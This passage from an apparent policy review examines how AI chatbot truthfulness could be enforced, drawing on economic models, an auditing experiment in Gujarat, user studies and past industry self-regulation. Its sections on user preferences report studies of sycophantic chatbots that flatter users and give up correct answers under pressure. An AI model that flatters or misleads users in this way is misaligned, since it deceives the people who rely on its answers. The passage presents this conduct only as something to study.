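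Suppose a truthfulness law would be worth $100 million to users and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million. Users would gain $70 million by campaigning, so companies would have to offer voluntary improvements worth at least that much to prevent a campaign. If the campaign cost $90 million, $10 million of improvements would be enough, and if it cost more than $100 million, companies wouldn't need to offer any. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, as measured by membership of conservation groups, was higher.

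Chatbot users seem to face high campaign costs, because there are a great many of them, most individual falsehoods do them little harm, and they don't know about many of the others. Voluntary rules adopted under such a weak threat would probably be weak too. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) makes a related point about programmes in which a government offers publicity and modest help to firms that meet a target. It argues that these programmes may be feeble tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger, whereas other economists had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation.

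An industry body can also adopt rules and then enforce them weakly. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that chooses how often to investigate its members for fraud and how heavily to punish them. The members then compete for customers under that policy. Because the body serves its members, it enforces less than customers would want, which gives otherwise competitive firms some of the power of a monopoly.

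The result changes if the government can also investigate members. The industry body then investigates just enough of them to keep the government from stepping in. For example, if the body would prefer to investigate 2% of members a year but the government will step in below 6%, the body investigates 6% and the government never has to open a case. The threat can work even if government investigators are less efficient than the industry's own. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment whose results matched these predictions.

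A threat of this kind lasts longer than the one in Maxwell and colleagues' model. A campaign for legislation can fade once companies have made their promises, whereas an agency with investigators can check every year whether they kept them. But the agency has to be capable of the job, and if nobody in government can measure a chatbot's falsehood rate, the industry body has no reason to take the threat seriously. The threat also applies only to the body's members, and a developer abroad may never join.

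*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models how enforcement by an industry body can leave customers worse off. Customers can punish bad performance by taking their business elsewhere, and the industry's investigations partly displace this punishment. This would matter less for chatbots than for stockbrokers if chatbot users seldom notice bad performance.

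### How large a fine has to be

Under a statutory standard, the company itself decides whether breaking the rule is worth the risk. If it cares only about money, it will comply when

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

If skipping truthfulness work saves a company $10 million and the regulator has a 2% chance of catching the company, the fine must exceed $10 million / 0.02 = $500 million to deter it. A $100 million fine would have an expected cost of only $2 million. If the regulator raised the chance of detection to 10%, any fine above $100 million would be enough.

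A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore calculates the expected payment as the chance of a successful claim multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. The same limit applies to fines. If regulators detect 2% of violations, a developer with $300 million expects to lose at most $6 million, so no fine will deter it from a violation that saves it $10 million. The regulator would have to catch more than one violation in thirty. A legal cap on fines limits deterrence in the same way, even when a company could pay more.

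The simple condition also assumes that a company that complies is never fined. This is unrealistic because graders of AI statements make mistakes. If a complying company still had a 1% chance of a fine, compliance would lower the risk only from 2% to 1%, and the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. Reducing grading errors can therefore improve deterrence as much as increasing inspections.

Chatbot errors should be easier to detect than most corporate misconduct, because anyone can gather the evidence by asking questions. If a chatbot gets 1% of voting questions wrong, a regulator who asks it 200 has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. A chatbot with half that error rate would still make at least one error in 63% of such tests. If doing the work takes a company from the higher rate to the lower one, its chance of a fine falls by 23 percentage points, so the fine must exceed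 about $43 million to make the work worthwhile. That is less than a tenth of $500 million, and a larger sample with a limit on the error rate would separate the two companies better. The harder task would then be proving that the errors were negligent.

Recent models of AI audits also treat inspection as a choice. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor decides how intensively to check whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model when the law requires it, and the company decides how thoroughly to remove the data. The auditor receives revenue from fines, pays for inspections and knows the relevant technical characteristics of the company's model, which a truthfulness regulator might not know. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out the best audit policies against agents who may lie, but leaves open the case of noisy or partial audits, which includes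 truthfulness audits.

### Rules in advance or liability after harm

The state can let victims sue instead of setting a standard and inspecting for compliance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) compares the two approaches according to who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

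Companies usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets a single standard suited to the average risk, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. A single limit on errors for medical chatbots and tools for novelists would likewise be too lax for the chatbots and too strict for the tools. But AI developers know less about their products than most manufacturers do, and outsiders found many of the election errors. When Shavell extends the model to a regulator who knows something about the risk that the companies do not, regulation has a larger role.

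The largest AI companies could pay for the harm from most individual falsehoods, but small developers and volunteers who publish models for anyone to run often could not. Even a large company might struggle to pay if its chatbot gave millions of people the same bad financial advice.

The best argument for setting rules in advance is that most victims will never sue. A voter who misses an election because an AI system gave her the wrong date would have trouble putting a price on her vote, and she may not remember where she got the date. In Shavell's model, if victims sue successfully over only one harm in a hundred, a company takes as much care to prevent a $10,000 harm as it would to prevent a $100 harm it was certain to pay for.

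Liability normally costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator checks everybody. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this advantage is inherent. It is less certain for AI falsehoods because, as Evans and colleagues noted, checking whether a statement is false is much quicker than checking what harm it did. Liability would still be cheaper for rare falsehoods that do large and obvious damage, such as a false accusation that gets someone fired.

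Shavell's formal model generally favours combining an advance standard with liability. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than it requires. If lawsuits are too unlikely to have that effect, liability adds nothing and the standard should be as high as it would be on its own. Both could be useful for chatbots that give medical advice, where victims have serious injuries and some record of what they read. Preventing errors about election dates would depend almost entirely on the advance standard.

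### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes dividing the regulator's work between government and private regulators. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make choices about values. The government would therefore set the outcomes and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and could switch. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

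For voting information, a government might require chatbots to answer at least 95% of ordinary questions, with at most 1% of answers false. One private regulator might sample real conversations, and another might build automated tests that run before every update. Meta would hire whichever suited it. The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience rather than leniency, because any whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, treats the government's control over outcomes as the main difference from self-regulation.

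The scheme therefore depends on the government's power to revoke a private regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government needs enough expertise to measure outcomes, and that each field needs several regulators so that revoking one licence doesn't leave companies without a regulator. They suggest that the government might limit each regulator's share of the market. But a government able to measure the falsehood rate of every chatbot could also fine the companies directly. Private regulators would then have to justify their fees by inventing better methods, or by inspecting systems before release, when the government has no public answers to sample.

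In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game to examine how the government should reward private regulators. In the main example, two AI companies race for a prize worth 100 points. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Ignoring small costs, each company expects 50 points if both are careful. A company that skips precautions while its rival is careful expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. If both skip them, each expects 30. Each company is therefore tempted to skip precautions, although both would do better if both were careful.

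A private regulator can either spend 1 point on good tests, which catch a reckless company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. The companies see its choice before deciding whether to be careful, and at these values good tests make care worthwhile for them.

Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 points for each reckless company they catch. If a regulator's good tests deter all its clients from being reckless, it collects no bounties and loses 1 point, while a lazy regulator breaks even. In simulations with 50 companies and 50 regulators, where each side copied whatever earned the most, nearly all the regulators ended up lazy and the companies reckless. A bounty might also tempt regulators to exaggerate what they find.

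Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays 1.2 points by default and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed a reckless client. The regulator with good tests now earns 0.2 points, while the lazy one loses its payment and earns nothing. In general the payment has to exceed

cost of good tests / (1 − ℓ²)

where ℓ is the chance that a lazy regulator catches a reckless company anyway. The square appears because the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in the race. If ℓ is zero, any payment above 1 point is enough, and if ℓ is 0.5, the payment must exceed 1.33.

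This works only if companies respond to good tests. If they are reckless whatever the regulator does, a regulator with good tests keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses about 0.57 points on average. The payment would have to exceed 2.8 points to make good tests worthwhile, and even then the tests would catch reckless companies without deterring them.

Vigilant incentives also need someone to discover what the regulators missed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites a result by the economist David Rahman that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations and checking whether the monitor reports them. A government could apply this to truthfulness by submitting a chatbot that it had altered to give several wrong election dates, and withholding payment from any private regulator that passed it.

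Bova and colleagues found that regulatory markets struck a better balance than direct regulation, but this result depends on what they count as a drawback. They assume that the government would detect recklessness as well as private regulators do. In their simulations, the government stopped all the recklessness that was bad for society, but it also punished companies in cases where the gain from speed outweighed the risk. Private regulators gave up in those cases because good tests were no longer profitable.

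They illustrate such a case with misinformation from language models. They suppose a risk of disaster around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed from releasing models that still confidently make things up. Since 0.5 × 4 = 2, recklessness is worth twice as much as caution, and regulation mostly does harm. The numbers are illustrative, and the fourfold gain looks too high in 2026. The best scores on AA-Omniscience rose steeply while companies kept releasing new models, so factual performance can evidently improve during fast development. The example also leaves out harm to people outside the company. When Bova and colleagues added outside harm equal to a fifth of the benefit from getting the technology sooner, regulatory markets did much better. That version fits truthfulness better because misled users bear most of the harm from false statements.

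### Where the models agree and conflict

Nearly all of these models rely on a version of the deterrence condition. A party that could gain by being lax stays strict only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the gain.

| Who might be lax | What they gain | What they could lose | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | A bribe, or a client's repeat business | Future fees | Customers |
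| Industry that wants no law | The cost of better systems | Its freedom from legislation | Users and voters |
| Industry body | Less trouble for its members | Control over investigations | The government |
| AI company under a statute | The cost of compliance | A fine or damages | Regulators, auditors or victims |
| Licensed private regulator | The cost of good tests | Its payment or licence | The government |

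The last column is where AI differs most from the markets economists had in mind. Customers and victims often miss false statements, so arrangements that depend on them are weaker than the models predict. Regular outside testing would help in every row. For example, published test results can expose a certifier that passed a bad chatbot, even if no customer complained.

Competition has different effects in these models. It makes certifiers reveal more in Lizzeri's model and encourages better methods in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but it removes the future profits that keep a certifier honest in Strausz's. Licensing does not fully solve this problem, because a private regulator that makes no profit loses little when it loses its licence. The vigilant payment could address this. If the government guarantees honest regulators a margin, they can compete on their methods and still have profits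 to lose. Taxpayers or AI companies would have to fund that margin.

The models also differ on whether a company that meets the official standard should still face lawsuits. Shavell would usually keep both the standard and the lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that complying with standards set in advance should sometimes shield a company from liability, because courts make errors, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages useful new products. A court is unlikely to err about a wrong election date, so there is little reason to protect the company in that case. The case for protection is stronger where experts disagree about what is true, but the official standard is also more likely to be wrong there.

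## Experiments on auditors, labels and users

Theoretical models can show when a certifier has a reason to cheat or a customer has a reason to pay for accuracy, but experiments are needed to test whether real auditors and customers behave that way. The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in India, and the evidence on customers comes mostly from online studies of people using AI systems.

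### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to file a pollution audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

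The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 plants to put under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in it, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the remeasurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

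At the other plants, under the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Remeasurements showed that the true figure was about 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the remeasurements. The auditors were apparently making up numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

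The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better firms. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the remeasurements.

The plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly.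 The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Honest certification of chatbots could have a similarly uneven effect. If a regulator punished only the worst systems, the average rate of falsehood might drop, but hardly any more systems might become reliable enough to use without checking their answers.

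A scheme for AI could copy the assignment and payment rules almost directly. Developers would pay into a fund, and an outside body would choose their certifiers. Developers could then no longer take next year's business elsewhere. Rechecking should also be cheaper than in Gujarat, where engineers had to visit the plants. If the outside body rechecked each certificate with a probability of 20%, the chance of rechecking at least one of a certifier's five false certificates would be 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

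It would be harder to prove that a chatbot certifier had cheated. The Gujarat engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically ten days after the audit. A certifier of chatbots could blame a discrepancy on a software update or a different grader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and automatically downgrading or reviewing a certificate when the system changes materially. Both would help, but recheckers would also need access to the version that the certifier tested. Without all this, certifiers' pay could depend on luck rather than accuracy.

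Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could also leave if it disliked its assigned certifier. Even in Gujarat, where failure to file an audit could lead to closure, about 30% of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year. Some of them disputed that the rule applied to them. The reform therefore fits a statutory or hybrid design much better than pure self-regulation.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short to show whether auditors and recheckers would eventually collude.

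### What labels do to trust and choice

An honest certificate is useful only if it also influences people. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants read about a fictional AI system, such as MyJob, which screened job applications. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it. All participants then rated their trust in the system and their intention to use such systems on seven-point scales.

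The label raised intended use by 1.1 points among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages. In a second sample of 232, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points, and a detailed label that listed the requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The effect was much smaller in the third and best sample, 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. The detailed label raised their average intended use by 0.6 points, from 3.4 to 4.0. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music recommendations.

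Labelling some systems also reduced people's intention to use unlabelled ones. In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system rated their intended use of an unlabelled one at 3.0, against 3.3 among people who had seen no labels. This supports the concern that certification could take customers away from a truthful but uncertified developer.

These results show that people believe labels, but not that labels make them well informed. Nobody used MyJob, and participants couldn't tell a deserved label from a bought one, so their trust would presumably have risen just as much for a bad system. The label also covered trustworthiness in general, not truthfulness specifically. Interviews in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) suggest that labels can ease worries about privacy, but that worries about how well a system performs are harder to address.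 A truthfulness certificate would have to address those worries about performance.

Other studies have found that labels do not affect trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns mathematical checks on software that gives investment advice, cites one from 2008 and another from 2024 on AI certification labels. Its subtitle suggests that verification might change how people invest without changing the trust they report, so ratings of trust may be a poor guide to what people do.

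In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people about ten cents for each correct answer on 30 problems, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed cancer. Participants could answer each problem themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw just the systems' names, while others also saw accuracy scores. The scores were useful but imperfect, since a third of the bad systems had high scores.

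People who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The scores changed which systems people chose but not how often they used AI. A truthfulness certificate should have this effect, which is a point in favour of publishing scores rather than a simple seal.

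A separate group of 30 people had enough information to identify a good system every time, but still handed over only 58% of the problems. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

The experiment probably overstates the effect scores would have for chatbots. Unlike most chatbot users, participants learned after each problem whether the answer was right, and they earned money for accuracy. The good and bad systems also differed by 75 percentage points, far more than GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark did in the ISD election test.

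### Warnings that a chatbot may be wrong

A warning is cheaper than a certificate and can go on every system. Italy has already required companies to give warnings. The idea is that people who know a chatbot makes mistakes will check what it tells them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarises a randomised experiment that comes close to testing this. 400 people used AI advice to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the AI was unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance (accepting bad advice) in at least some versions of the task. But people generally got no better at knowing when to rely on the AI, and in some conditions they became more confident after making bad decisions.

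A warning can reduce overreliance and still do harm. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user accepts all its answers. If a warning makes her reject a random quarter of them, and her own guesses are right half the time, she will be right in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5% of cases. She accepts fewer falsehoods but ends up with more wrong answers overall. The warning helps only if it leads her to check answers or to reject mainly wrong ones.

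The largest of these experiments concerned flattery rather than factual errors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Participants saw either no banner, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

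The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not measurably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The data are still compatible with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test a warning that the chatbot may make mistakes, and people may find it easier to discount a doubtful fact, such as a date, than a compliment.

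The evidence on whether disclaimers backfire is weaker. In its subtitle, *The Transparency Trap* (2026) blames them for overconfidence, but its 52 respondents were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology. They rated their own trust on a five-point scale, and the researchers did not measure whether respondents read the disclaimer or checked anything.

Fact-checking doesn't always keep users from being misled, either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet they agreed more often with a warm-sounding chatbot when it was wrong. Some who trusted the chatbot used it to check its own answers. Even distrustful participants tended to judge other sources against the chatbot's answer, because they had read it first.

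Changes to the answers themselves look more promising than banners. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers matched its answer in nine cases and differed in four. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, questioned it further and reached the right answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes a larger follow-up experiment, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. An enforcer might therefore do more good by requiring sources that users can open than another disclaimer.

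### Whether users prefer truthful answers

Optional certification also needs customers who want truthful systems, and people say they do when asked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted people's descriptions of the AI they wanted into values. Truthfulness was the most common, requested by 49% of respondents, followed by a value covering helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%.

People's choices looked different in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for which 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems: one sycophantic (it agreed with and flattered them), one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it were especially likely to say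 that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many therefore seem to have known that they were choosing it for company rather than for better advice.

But users can also mistake flattery for quality. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had more trust in the reliability and integrity of a sycophantic model. This is a problem for certifiers, because customers who think their chatbot is already reliable have little reason to look for a certificate.

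In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared user ratings with test scores. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. All four scored between 53% and 55% on neutral exam questions, but their scores differed widely when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most sycophantic one 9%.

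Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, against 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary one. Participants rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. A developer who wanted high ratings would therefore have a reason not to make this model put accuracy first, but no reason to add flattery.

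In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions, so users who put up with the blunter assistant saw little benefit.

These results don't prove that people dislike accuracy. The question of whether a four-day week is a good idea has no correct answer, so nobody in the discussions was rejecting an established fact. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, and people may have minded only the tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems. A polite system that corrected people only on matters of fact might do much better. The experiments also didn't compare a confident answer with an honest "I don't know", which certified systems would presumably have to say more often.

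People who sincerely want accuracy might still not choose the more accurate chatbot, because they judge accuracy by what they already believe. Suppose a user is wrong about 20% of the things she discusses. A perfectly accurate chatbot will contradict her on that 20%, and she will count those answers as errors. A chatbot that always agrees with her will be wrong 20% of the time but seem perfectly accurate to her, so she may choose it even though she wants the truth.

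People also want several things at once. A survey question about AI in general draws attention to truthfulness, but someone arguing with her sister wants sympathy, and the harm from a false answer may come much later or fall on somebody else. By contrast, the participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment saw accuracy scores, found out at once whether each answer was right and earned money if it was. They tended to avoid bad systems. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that demand for truth is strongest where users can see errors and are harmed by them. If so, tax or medical advice would be a better market for voluntary certificates than everyday conversation.

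*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certificates but concedes that they may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough. It adds that certificates in other sectors became important when market and policy conditions gave them force. A large employer or government department could help create those conditions by buying only certified systems, and it has more reason than most individuals to count errors.

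### Whom people trust to enforce the rules

A label is unlikely to reassure people who distrust its issuer. Fathom, an American nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, interviewed 2,036 people between August 28 and September 4, 2025. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Only 43% were confident that government and companies could work together to regulate AI effectively.

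A later poll in Fathom's *AI Governance* found the same order at higher levels, with 71% for independent experts, 61% for technology companies and 51% for federal agencies. The result favors Fathom's own proposal, and the wording probably contributed to it. Respondents can easily think of something the government or a technology company has done wrong, but "independent experts" have no record to dislike. Respondents might be less enthusiastic about a particular certifier once they learned that the developer had chosen and paid it.

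Trust in government also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a survey from February 17–23, 2026, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", presumably because a Republican was president. A truthfulness standard run by a federal agency could lose the confidence of either party's voters after an election, even if the standard had not changed. Pew also asked in the same survey about companies' ability "to develop and use AI responsibly", but that is a different job from regulating it, so comparing the two answers would not show who people think should enforce the rules.

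British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, looks much more favourable to regulation. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* says that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But it is easier to support creating a regulator than to trust an existing one. 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, so many people evidently want a public enforcer but expect the industry to capture it.

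The best choice of enforcer may also vary by country. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) describes a Pew poll of 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and more people trusted the European Union than the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A certificate backed by the US government might therefore do little to reassure users of the same chatbot abroad.

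## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Other industries have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. Companies mostly chose whether to take part, so members may have differed from non-members before any rules existed.

### Chemical plants

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) shows that the program demanded little of members. Its pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a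 company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

US law requires factories to report their toxic releases, so King and Lenox could check the results. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies. After joining, they cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The evidence that members did worse is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between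 companies.

Toxic releases fell by nearly half industry-wide over the period, so the association could have cited its members' falling emissions as proof of success. Only the comparison with non-members casts doubt on that. Similarly, if AI companies adopted a voluntary truthfulness code, later gains in accuracy would not show that the code had worked, since models' scores on factual benchmarks have risen steeply without one.

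Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The programme may also have drawn critics' attention to non-members, whose progress sped up after 1990.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so this is equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The study tried to correct for companies' choice to join, partly by using their membership of the association before the programme existed. This assumes that earlier membership affected later pollution only through the programme, which is hard to verify.

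In 2005 the programme made independent certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no detectable effect on accidents. One likely reason is that a certifier can only check what the code requires. If the code requires management practices rather than lower emissions, a plant can pass an honest inspection and pollute as much as before. Similarly, an AI company could be certified as having a procedure for reducing hallucinations, but a voter who asks its model for the election date might be no more likely to get the right answer.

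The programme as a whole may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found fewer accidents at members' plants. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A chatbot's false statements are usually more like pollution, because they mostly harm people other than the company that provides it.

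King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. One detailed study described the institute as highly successful. It twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association behind Responsible Care had no comparable arrangement.

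### Privacy seals

TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to show that they handled personal data responsibly. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe wrote the rules and charged sites up to $7,999 a year, but relied mainly on the sites' descriptions of their own practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe also received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

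Edelman checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically, for example by giving each one a fresh email address and counting the junk mail that arrived. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Sites with the seal were still more likely to fail after Edelman allowed for popularity, and the same was true among sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. His explanation is that untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal and could easily get one.

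Membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But Edelman had only recent data on behaviour, so this comparison assumes that sites that were bad in 2006 had always been bad.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor's standard also differed from TRUSTe's, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a certifier can improve every site it handles and still end up with a worse group than average if bad sites are keener to apply. Edelman's comparison shows that a visitor who picked sites because they had the seal would have roughly doubled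 her chance of landing on a bad one, but it doesn't show whether sites behaved better after they were certified.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites failed. At the ordinary rate about seven would have failed, so the difference could be luck. Among the more complex sites, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine therefore looks better than TRUSTe, but it is hard to say that it identified unusually good sites. It also stayed small, had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants.

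### Age ratings for video games

In the United States, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives video games age ratings. The industry's trade association founded it in 1994. Publishers have to tell the ESRB what a game contains, and shops promise not to sell games rated M (for ages 17 and over) to younger teenagers. The ESRB's *Our History* dates the board's first system of fines and other sanctions to 2000. In 2006 the ESRB raised the maximum fine for hiding content to $1 million and set up a council of leading retailers. According to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), secret shoppers audit the council's members twice a year.

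The FTC ran its own checks by sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent. In 2000, 85% of them bought an M-rated game. That share fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003, 42% in the winter of 2005–06 and about 20% by 2008. It was 13% in both the 2010–11 and 2012 surveys.

Part of the later fall occurred because the FTC changed which shops it visited. The 2005–06 survey included 100 local and regional sellers, where 63% of the teenagers succeeded, compared with 35% at national sellers. The 2010–11 results cover only six big chains. A fairer comparison is therefore between 35% and 13%. That is still a large improvement, but it may not apply to small shops.

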